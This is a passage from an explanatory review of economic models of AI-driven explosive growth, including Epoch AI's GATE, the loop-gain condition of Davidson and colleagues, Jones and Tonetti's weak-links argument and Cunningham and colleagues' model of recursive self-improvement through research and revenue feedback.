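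Once AI can do every task, θ is 1, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for AI workers. Better chips and algorithms can still make growth accelerate for a while, but both have ceilings, so the growth rate in GATE levels off in the long run instead of rising without limit. When Epoch AI describes GATE's results as "explosive growth", it means growth above 30% a year. An optional setting adds land or natural resources as a third input, which lowers θ below 1 and eventually slows growth.

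### One planner for the whole world

All decisions in GATE belong to a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. The planner divides output among its five uses and compute between training and inference, with the aim of maximising

∫ e^(−(d−n)·t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

In this expression, c is consumption per person, n is population growth, and d is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At its default of 1.45, when consumption doubles, another dollar is worth about 37% as much as before. To find the best path, the program repeatedly adjusts 800 values, five for each of 160 years, until the total stops improving. It reports the first 80 years.

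In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each further step of automation will take, so it can invest before AI earns much. In the first simulated year, AI contributes little to output, but the planner diverts a large share of what the rest of the economy produces into chips and research, partly by investing less in ordinary machines and buildings. In the one-owner equation, this would be a reinvestment rate far above 100% of AI's income. The early boom in GATE depends mainly on expectations, and AI's output becomes an important source of funds only after automation is well under way.

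The planner weighs these costs. If consumption per person is growing by 20% a year, an investment has to return 34% a year to be worthwhile, because the people who benefit from it will be much richer than those who pay for it. A huge investment in 2025 is optimal only because returns in the model exceed the required rate.

Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid what *GATE* calls "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". As a result, the model contains no firms, prices, wages or interest rates. It has one stock of chips and one training run, and software improvements apply to every chip at once. The simulation calculates how much the world earns from AI, but not how that income is divided among companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. It also can't represent a firm that delays a product to protect its profits or rushes one out to beat a rival.

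Golub notes that competitive markets would reach the same result as the planner if they were complete and if inventors captured the full value of their research. Even then, the model would not determine which firm would win, because with constant returns to scale a large firm is no more efficient than a small one, and total output is the same however firms divide the market.

### Rapid growth before full automation

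Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do around 50 to 70%. This surprised them because they had expected the tasks that still needed people to hold growth back for longer.

The ceilings in the table help explain it. Raising the automation share from 10% to 30% lifts the ceiling on output by about half, so growth depends on how quickly the share rises. At a share of 30%, output grows by about 20% a year if AI takes over another 8 or 9% of all tasks each year, even without new machines and buildings. If AI took over only 2% of tasks a year, output would grow by less than 5%. The 20% figure therefore describes an economy that is automating very quickly, mostly because of the planner's early investment.

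When Epoch AI announced *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of GWP, about fifty times the level at the time. In the model, growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world could build enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

The $25 trillion for 2025 covers all AI investment. Potlogea and Ho attribute its size to the potential payoff from full automation, under which AI would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion the world's workers earn each year. It can therefore be worth investing heavily to get there sooner. Actual spending has remained far lower. AI data centres, hardware and networking accounted for 1.4% of US output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

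### Adding frictions

Three optional add-ons make the model less optimistic. The first reflects that a firm doesn't capture all the benefits of its research, because others learn from it. The planner then underestimates the return to research, by a factor of 10 in the test that Potlogea and Ho describe. In the second, the planner is unsure how far automation can go and assigns a 50% chance that it will stop at 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

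With all three add-ons switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. It passes 30% a year around the point of full automation. With only the first two add-ons, AI investment in the first year falls from 24% of gross world product to about 15%. The research add-on alone barely changes first-year AI investment, probably because it lowers the return to research but not to chips.

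Potlogea and Ho take this as evidence that rapid growth is a robust result, but it is a mild test. Although the planner worries that automation might stop at 30%, in the simulation it always continues to 100%, and the planner learns this as soon as AI passes 30%. The add-on therefore models how the fear of a ceiling affects investment, but not what would happen if automation actually stopped there.

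The test also kept ρ at −0.65. Potlogea and Ho report that stronger bottlenecks alone usually don't prevent the acceleration, apparently because displaced workers can move to tasks that haven't been automated. In the table, even with ρ at −5, the lowest value Epoch AI allows, automating half of all tasks can raise output by 70% if workers can move, but by at most 9% if they can't. Strong bottlenecks and immobile workers together could keep growth slow until automation was nearly complete. That combination is extreme, since some workers would surely change jobs, but it is the one most likely to overturn the result.

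### The early predictions

GATE's short-term figures attracted the most criticism. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. A world average that high would have to include cleaners in India and people who mine by hand in Africa. Benzell supposed that AI able to do any non-physical job arrived immediately and that a quarter of all work could be done without new equipment. To reach that growth, AI would still have to take over practically all of that quarter within two years.

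Changing the parameters doesn't help much. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values that the online version of GATE accepts and still got 10% growth in 2030. Conversely, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff, found even the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median forecast in *Comments from Ryan*, his review for Epoch AI. Both complaints suggest that the results depend heavily on the model's structure, which users can't change.

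Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. They offer several possible reasons for the gap between optimal and actual investment, including expected regulation and taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and investors' reluctance to depart from the norm. They admit that they can't tell which matters most, and that GATE may be wrong in ways that are obvious to investors. They still see its results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

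That inference seems weak. Investment in 2025 was the first of GATE's predictions that anyone could check, and the default figure is over a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that major AI firms spent in 2024. An error that large is stronger evidence against the model than against investors' judgment. Golub also questions whether the bias is toward underinvestment. Firms don't capture all the benefits of AI research, but they don't bear all of its risks to society either, and in a winner-take-all market they may overinvest to secure a monopoly. Potlogea and Ho accept that the harms of AI development have to be counted too.

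Benzell would replace the optimising planner with a saving rate that users enter. A single planner doesn't reflect that governments can raise or lower national saving through their deficits, or that automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Davidson's preset schedule works roughly like a user-entered saving rate. But investors then don't react when AI turns out to be more or less valuable than expected, and that reaction was GATE's main addition.

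### Robots, regulation and competition

The model treats physical work like any other. When AI has enough training and inference compute for a task, digital workers can do it without a robot or other special equipment. Epoch AI acknowledged this when it announced *GATE* and named it as one reason for the model's unrealistic results. According to the paper, the model doesn't distinguish physical work from other work because nobody has good measurements of what robots would cost or produce. The omission matters most in the early years. Benzell and Fradkin point out that full automation would mean replacing much of the world's existing equipment, and that even the switch to electric cars is far from complete.

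Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Not Feeling the AGI* (2025), objected that GATE also ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles. Epoch AI lists rules reserving work for human lawyers or judges as a possible later addition. For now, users could approximate some of these obstacles by lowering ρ. Benzell recommends a low ρ for a related reason. GATE assumes that any two tasks are equally easy to substitute for each other, whether they are trimming hedges and pouring coffee or two steps of the same operation. He argues that most pairs may be easy to substitute, but the minority that are not will determine how fast the economy can grow.

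The lack of competition probably makes GATE too optimistic as well. Potlogea and Ho note that firms with market power might expand the digital workforce more slowly than the planner does. Rival developers would also duplicate each other's training, and Benzell suggests dividing the model's training compute by five to allow for this. The effect would be modest. A fivefold reduction is 0.7 orders of magnitude, which lowers the automation share by about ten percentage points at any given time, and Benzell guesses that it might delay the results by a year.

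### Progress outside AI

Other omissions make GATE too pessimistic. The general level of technology, A, never rises, so AI can do more of the world's existing work but can't invent a better factory or a new drug. Benzell and Fradkin doubt this assumption even in simple cases. For example, AI that decided when to heat and cool a warehouse would make the building itself more productive, a gain GATE leaves out.

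Epoch AI left out this kind of progress partly for mathematical reasons. *GATE* explains that if AI could also raise A, output would reach infinity in finite time for many parameter values. The planner's problem would then be very hard to solve, because future consumption would be unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu derived unlimited acceleration from the same channel, so GATE's lack of such acceleration is not evidence against their argument.

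### Why software can't take off alone

Greenblatt thought GATE represented how AI automation earns money that then pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did. His main criticism was that it effectively ignores superhuman AI. Digital workers in GATE can do a person's job, but never better than a person could, so once AI has enough training for every human task, more training has no value. He also criticized GATE for not separately accounting for the compute that researchers use in experiments, which he believed was larger than the amount used for training or for useful inference.

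These choices make it very hard for software to improve itself without a boom in the wider economy. At the start of the simulation, spending $5 billion a year on research doubles software efficiency annually. Because λ is so low, the planner would have to spend about $25 trillion a year on software research to improve efficiency tenfold in a year.

Epoch AI derived λ from an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers, based mostly on the chess program Stockfish. It multiplied this by 0.35, assuming that a larger budget doesn't bring in proportionately more research labour. The adjustment makes sense as long as research depends on scarce people, but the model keeps it after AI can do every task. The adjustment also raises β for software, measured against spending, to about 2.3, whereas Davidson's 0.8 is low enough for software to take off on its own.

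Potlogea and Ho concede that software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude a year in GATE only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year. GATE therefore assumes, rather than demonstrates, that software can't take off alone. A low λ could still be right. In a July 2026 report listed in *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers may make limited progress because research is hard to divide into separate pieces and recombine.

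### Later work on the model

Epoch AI does not appear to have released a new version of GATE since these criticisms. Its economic research from May to October 2026 includes no update, and in late November 2026 its documentation still left productivity growth to "future versions".

The model is also hard to check. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes more than forty parameters, a "clunky" method of solving for the best path, and add-ons that can make the simulation unstable. The author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the online version from the paper. The copy predicted much lower growth than the original, and the author attributed the difference to mistakes in the copy.

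Epoch AI warns that the original program also sometimes fails to find the best path, and advises anyone who gets a surprising result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result persists.

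## The feedback-network model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026)

GATE has so many parameters that it is often hard to tell which ones produced a surprising result. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues (2026) reduce the reinvestment loop to a sum of four terms, and growth is explosive if the sum exceeds 1. They estimate that this would happen if AI took over only 13% of the tasks people now do, spread evenly across production and research. The estimate assumes that no task becomes a bottleneck, although they think bottlenecks matter in reality.

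The approach comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which models an economy with one stock of capital and one stock of ideas. Ideas raise output, output pays for more capital, and capital that does research tasks produces more ideas. In this model, output can reach infinity in finite time even if machines do only some of the tasks in production and research.

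Davidson and colleagues divide the stock of ideas into software, hardware, and technology in the rest of the economy. AI can automate a different fraction of the work in each kind of research and in production.

### How the loops add up

If people do all the research, diminishing returns prevent an explosion. Each 1% improvement in software takes β% more research effort, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress, and a steadily growing number produces exponential growth at best.

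Now suppose that AI does a fraction fS of the tasks in software research. The amount of work it can do depends on effective compute. If effective compute rises by 1%, research effort rises by fS%, and software efficiency eventually rises by fS/βS%. Better software increases effective compute, so the gain feeds back into research. With βS at 1 and half the tasks automated, the original 1% rise leads to further rises of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the effect dies out. Growth sustains itself only if fS/βS is above 1.

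Hardware research adds another feedback path. The same AI helps to design chips, which improves them by fH/βH%. In this technological feedback loop, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design. Together, the two kinds of research can sustain an explosion even when each is too weak to do so alone, because both add to the same effective compute.

In the economic feedback loop, which is standard in growth theory, output funds more capital, which raises output further. If capital's share of income, α, is 0.4, then 1% more output funds 1% more capital, which raises output by another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on. The total increase is 1/(1−α) times the original increase, or about 1.67 times.

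Automation strengthens the loop because the capital that output buys now includes chips that do people's work. When AI does a fraction fY of the work in production, 1% more effective compute directly raises output by (1−α)·fY%. The extra capital bought with this output multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α), so output and spending on chips rise by fY% in total. Through research outside computing, the same 1% increase in compute also improves general technology by fA/βA%, which raises output, and therefore spending on chips, by fA/((1−α)·βA)%.

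Adding the four effects gives the condition for explosive growth:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)·βA) > 1

The left side is the percentage by which effective compute rises again after an initial increase of 1%. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, calls the equivalent quantity in the 2019 model the "loop gain".

### From 13% to 20%

Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology, with a labour share (1−α) of 0.6. The table shows how much each activity contributes with these values.

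| Where AI takes over tasks | Added to the loop gain by each 10% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Production | 0.10 |
| Software research | 0.10 |
| Hardware research | 0.50 |
| Other research | 0.05 |

If AI automates the same fraction of tasks everywhere, the loop gain reaches 1 when that fraction is 13%. If AI automates tasks only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 17% of those tasks, and in hardware research alone it is 20%. Automating all software research contributes 1 to the loop gain by itself, and also automating 5% of everything else brings the loop gain to about 1.33.

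Hardware has such a large weight because chips have historically improved by about 5% for each 1% increase in research effort. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on their paper, the same economists write that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in production, but the formula gives a factor of five when β is 0.2.

Automation has little effect on growth at first and a very large effect near the threshold for explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. At 8%, the loop gain is 0.6, so an initial boost and all the feedback it causes add up to 2.5 times the boost. At 12%, the loop gain is 0.9 and the total is more than ten times the boost.

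### What reinvestment can and can't do

If AI does all the work in production but none in research, the loop gain is exactly 1. Growth is then exponential, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for AI workers, and can become explosive only if AI also does some of the research.

This is compatible with the review by Trammell and Korinek, which concludes that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. The loop gain determines whether growth accelerates without limit, and an economy can grow very fast without that acceleration. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, a fully automated economy could grow by 30% a year. An economy that had automated 21% of its hardware research and nothing else would be past the threshold for unlimited acceleration, but its growth might look ordinary for decades.

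Growth in the fully automated economy could still rise if people kept improving its technology. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate would then increase without bound but remain finite at every date. They distinguish this kind of growth explosion from one that reaches infinity.

The share of output that society saves and invests doesn't appear in the condition. Raising it from 10% to 20% doubles chip purchases at any level of output, but a 1% rise in output still raises those purchases by 1%. A higher share therefore changes the speed of the feedback but not its strength.

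Jones gives a proof for the 2019 model. The original chapter contained an error, which Phil Trammell found, and Jones later gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and published its solution. The proof replaces capital and ideas with powers of themselves, k and a, which removes the diminishing returns of each stock to itself:

dk/dt = c₁·aⁿ − d·k

da/dt = c₂·kᵐ

The exponent n measures how strongly ideas raise capital, m measures how strongly capital raises ideas, and d is proportional to depreciation. Both stocks reach infinity in finite time if m·n is greater than 1. The saving rate affects only the constant c₁, which helps determine when that happens. Depreciation doesn't change the threshold either, because the term aⁿ eventually outgrows it.

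In the opening example, halving the firm's reinvestment rate at the start would stop its growth even with θ at 1.2, because its purchases would only replace the chips that wear out. In Jones's equations, by contrast, a lower saving rate postpones the explosion but can't prevent it, because ideas never wear out and accumulate even when saving is low, until investment outpaces depreciation.

The result holds only while the saving rate stays constant and above zero, but people might stop investing. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. As machines speed up the first step, new inventions displace old ones sooner, so human research earns less. In the limit, human research earns nothing and growth tapers off, even though the technology for faster growth exists.

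The saving rate can also rise. The recent growth of AI compute came mostly from spending a larger share of output on chips, which can't continue forever, so it is not evidence that the loop gain is above 1. (The 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues applies a similar condition to one firm's revenue.)

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years, which they call a singularity. The six years are counted from when software research is fully automated, not from 2026.

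Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, two of which they mention in their column. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about ten each year. An economy that began with a loop gain of 1.33 but much slower progress would take far longer to explode.

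The timing also depends on how software and chips interact. With β at 1 and research fully automated, each software improvement adds just enough AI researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Software would therefore improve at a constant rate if the stock of chips stayed the same. In the simplest version of the equation, doubling the chips doubles that rate. If compute kept doubling every seven months, software would improve about eleven times as fast after two years. Faster software progress would also speed up the automated 5% of hardware research.

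Six years is probably too short even if the estimates of β are right. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and the standard research equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that even an infinite number of top AI researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. These delays matter most towards the end of the simulation, when years of progress have to fit into days.

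Davidson and colleagues add that an explosion could take many decades if the loop gain is only slightly above 1. Passing the threshold therefore implies little about when growth would become noticeable.

### How fast automation has to advance

The 13% threshold assumes a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which 1% more AI labour has the same percentage effect on output however much AI labour there already is. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, that effect shrinks as AI becomes plentiful. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". An economy could pass the threshold when AI is scarce and drop below it again as effective compute grows.

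Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, provide evidence that this has happened with earlier machines. By their measure, the share of US business tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. With Cobb–Douglas production, capital's share of income would have risen by about as much, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. The measure is weak because it comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when industries automated each task, but the gap is so large that the historical evidence still seems firmly against Cobb–Douglas.

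Automation can offset the dampening if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes them over fast enough. A formula from Aghion and colleagues indicates roughly how fast. To keep AI's influence on output constant, the ratio of automated to human tasks has to rise by about (1−σ)% for every 1% increase in AI labour relative to human labour. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 1 for Cobb–Douglas and lower when bottlenecks are stronger.

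The table applies this formula to an economy that starts with 13% of its tasks automated. It uses σ values of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, and 0.6, which is close to GATE's.

| Increase in AI labour | Automation needed, σ = 0.3 | Automation needed, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| 10-fold | 43% | 27% |
| 100-fold | 79% | 49% |
| 1,000-fold | 95% | 70% |

If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, each row comes roughly a year after the last. With σ at 0.3, AI would have to take over another 30% of all tasks in the first year and 36% in the second. With σ at 0.6, it would need 14% and then about 21%, which is still very fast. Once the 13% threshold is crossed, growth therefore speeds up for a while and then slows again, unless AI goes on to do most tasks within a few years.

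Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate. Growth becomes explosive only if that fraction keeps rising or machines take over every task by some date.

### Jones's case for a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". They calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks in infinite quantity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share x of current costs, output rises by a factor of

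1/(1−x)^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite automation of all cognitive work, which is about a third of the economy by the paper's estimate, would raise output by 18%. These gains depend heavily on σ. With σ at two-thirds, the value implied by Davidson's 2023 model, the same automation would raise output by 125%.

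Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas lead to more automation, which in turn leads to more ideas. As in the feedback-network model, growth explodes if a measure of the feedback exceeds 1, and the saving rate doesn't affect that measure. The measure is 0.95 if machines keep improving at the rate they have across US business, and 2.06 if they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry.

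In the business calibration, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. It would eventually approach 19% a year, but weak links make the rise extremely slow. In the computer calibration, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The explosion takes about 40 years even though the feedback is much stronger than the 1.33 in the six-year simulation.

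This difference arises partly because the whole economy initially grows by 4.2% a year, while effective compute grows tenfold. A one-equation approximation in Jones and Tonetti's appendix gives 23 years for the same feedback and starting growth. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slowness of the full simulation to weak links.

The outcome also depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth in both calibrations eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume workers improve. In another example, people do 5% of tasks and machines do an infinite amount of the rest. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold.

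This is a serious objection to the claim that 13% automation is enough, but a weaker one to the six-year scenario. Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas, and the same process automates research and production, so it can't represent a world in which AI does all software research but little else. Their measurements are also uncertain. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

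Critics also doubt that automation will be so gradual. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of what appears to be a later version of the paper. In the table above, the timing of automation matters at least as much as the value of σ.

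In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that AI would have to remove the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerated, and that research has weak links too. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. AIs that could choose their own hypotheses would remove this weak link but would still need compute for experiments.

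How much the need for experiments would slow AI research depends mainly on the elasticity between experiments and thinking. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a common formula to calculate how much an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress. The formula implies that progress would be about thirty times as fast with an elasticity of about 0.83, but only about a third faster with an elasticity of 0.3. No good estimate for AI research exists, and either figure could be badly wrong.

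### How firm are the estimates of β?

The values of β come from earlier studies of how much research past progress required. The table below shows the main results recalculated with one assumption changed at a time, still without bottlenecks.

| Assumption | Threshold for equal automation everywhere | Loop gain with all software research and 5% of other tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 1.33 |
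| Software β of 0.8, as in Davidson's 2023 model | 13% | 1.58 |
| Software β of 2.3, as in GATE | 14% | 0.76 |
| Hardware β of 0.4 | 20% | 1.20 |
| No more hardware progress | 39% | 1.08 |

The 13% threshold depends mostly on hardware, while an explosion led by software research depends mostly on β for software. The estimate for the rest of the economy has little effect on either, which helps because a single number for all other research is bound to be crude.

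Ho and Whitfill estimate returns to software research for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates imply a β below 1 in all three fields, but the ranges are wide and extend above 1. Counting published papers as the research input misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, an idea inspired by work in computer vision.

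They also use data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. At continuous annual rates, its spending on compute grew by 130% and its staff by 85%, while the efficiency of language-model training across the field improved by 110%. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew by about 115%, which implies a β of 1.05. This estimate is close to the value Davidson and colleagues use, but it leaves out research at universities and assumes that software improved at a constant rate.

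Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if AI replaces all the human researchers but compute for experiments stays fixed, compute's two-thirds share cuts effective returns to a third of their size. All their central estimates then fall below the level needed for an explosion in software alone.

In the feedback-network model the economy can buy more compute for experiments, so the effect is smaller. With β at 1 and software research fully automated, the original condition allows an explosion if AI does any work elsewhere. If two-thirds of software research depends on physical compute, AI has to do about 6% of the tasks elsewhere for an explosion to be possible. The 5% in the six-year simulation would then fall just short. Such a small change in the set-up shouldn't decide whether a singularity happens, and the fact that it does suggests the data can't settle the question.

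The value for hardware rests on a longer record, but holding β constant at 0.2 ignores the physical limits of chips, which Davidson's 2023 model includes. Every β also comes from research by people. Aghion and colleagues note that progress may slow because each generation has more to learn, a problem AI might avoid, or because the best ideas have already been found, which would hold back AI too.

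Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on early mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden to give a rough estimate of 50% for the chance that software research could sustain accelerating progress by itself, which fits a β close to 1. For chip technology the chance is about 65%, even though a hardware β of 0.2 would pass the threshold easily, so the estimate must reflect doubts that the formula leaves out. The estimate of about 80% for chip production seems high given the later condition, in which automating all production only reaches the threshold.

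Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose giving AI researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes, which would test directly whether experiments are a bottleneck. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This second test would require enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

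## Revenue as a feedback loop in the 2026 model of recursive self-improvement

The feedback-network model describes a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues use similar mathematics, but their output variable, Y, can stand for either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. If Y is revenue, AI can pay for its own improvement long before it visibly affects the economy. They derive the condition under which progress then keeps accelerating, but so far they have quantified only the part that doesn't involve money.

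Recursive self-improvement means, roughly, AI that helps build better AI. Some people use the term for any such feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential (METR, 2026). (METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper.) The paper therefore examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as the number of human researchers.

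### One firm instead of the whole economy

In the model, an AI system's capabilities (C) depend on the efficiency of its algorithms (A), its training compute (T) and its training data (D). More capable systems bring in more revenue, which buys more training compute and data. Revenue also buys experimental compute (E) for testing research ideas and inference compute (K) for running the AI systems that do research. People and AI systems use this compute to find better algorithms.

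If Y is GDP, the link from capabilities to output is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore speed up AI progress while GDP barely changes.

A single firm can also buy more chips without raising the price much, although this becomes less true as the firm grows. If the whole world tried to double its purchases, chip factories' capacity would limit it, a constraint that GATE represents with steep adjustment costs.

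A firm, however, has to find customers, and a better model can win them from rivals. Its revenue may therefore respond more strongly to capability than the industry's revenue does. That advantage shrinks once the firm has most of the market, and it may never appear if a rival releases an equally good model in the same month. So the revenue loop could be strong for a few years and then weaken, even if the models keep improving.

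Y can also stand for a firm's whole budget, including money from investors, who finance much of what AI companies spend. The loop then depends on how much more investors provide when capabilities improve. Investors' expectations can strengthen the loop well before customers pay, but those expectations can also reverse.

### The condition with revenue

Write e(X,Z) for the percentage by which X rises when Z rises by 1%, and Ȧ for the pace at which algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if

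research loop + indirect revenue loop + direct revenue loop > 1

where

- research loop = e(Ȧ,C) · e(C,A) / β
- indirect revenue loop = e(Y,C) · [e(C,T) + e(C,D)]
- direct revenue loop = e(Y,C) · [e(Ȧ,E) + e(Ȧ,K)] · e(C,A) / β

As before, β measures diminishing returns to research. In the research loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which improve AI further. In the indirect loop, better AI earns money that buys training compute and data, which improve the next system even if nobody finds a new algorithm. In the direct loop, the money AI earns buys compute for research.

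The sum is a loop gain like the one in the feedback-network model, but for capability instead of effective compute. The condition assumes that 1% more revenue eventually brings 1% more data and 1% more of each kind of compute, so the firm spends a constant share of its revenue on each.

An example with invented numbers shows how revenue can determine the outcome. Suppose that β is 1 and that 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.6% and raises revenue by 0.8%. Capability rises by 0.5% for each 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency or training compute, and by 0.25% for each 1% increase in data. Algorithmic improvement speeds up by 0.4% for each 1% increase in experimental compute, and by 0.2% for each 1% increase in inference compute.

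The research loop is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so research alone would fizzle out. The indirect loop adds 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and the direct loop adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. The sum is 1.14, so progress accelerates. The table shows what happens if revenue responds more or less strongly to capability while everything else stays the same.

| Rise in revenue per 1% of capability | Research loop | Indirect loop | Direct loop | Sum |
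|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.4% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 0.8% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| 1.4% | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 1.77 |

In this example, acceleration stops if competition or a saturated market pushes the revenue response below about 0.67%. In the last row, the indirect loop alone exceeds 1, so progress would accelerate even if algorithms never improved. Leaving data aside, the indirect loop is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, which is θ in the one-owner equation, so a firm with θ above 1 would see progress accelerate without any contribution from AI research.

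### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop. They omit the economic loops mostly for simplicity and because they expect those loops to be slower. They list estimating the economic loops as future work.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
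2. Doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which takes about 15% per point.

For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The research loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

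The actual productivity gain is estimated at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey about Claude Mythos Preview, engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point.

The paper acknowledges that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. But an average since early 2025 may understate the newest systems' contribution. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

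The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest rate among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

The paper also suggests using research spending to estimate how much research effort rises with each ECI point. If AI researchers make up a share S of that spending, the increase is γ·S, where γ measures the value of better models relative to more copies. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so the increase could reach 15% only if a company spent at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, but it is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six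 months, so that share must have started below 1%.

The loops that the calibration leaves out may be large enough to change the conclusion. At 9% per point, the research loop contributes about 0.6. The paper's growth rates also allow a rough guess at the indirect loop, which runs through training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, capability rises by about 17 ECI points a year. If revenue triples over the same year, it grows by 6 or 7% per point, and the indirect loop contributes about 0.4. The two loops then add up to about 1, before counting data or the direct loop.

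This guess is based on all revenue growth coming from better models, but some surely comes from customers who are only now adopting AI. If better models account for half the growth, the two loops add up to about 0.8. The evidence that AI research falls short of the threshold therefore doesn't show that an AI company with growing revenue also falls short.

### Five elasticities to measure

Adding the economic loops to the calibration would require five more elasticities, and only one of them has a reasonably good estimate.

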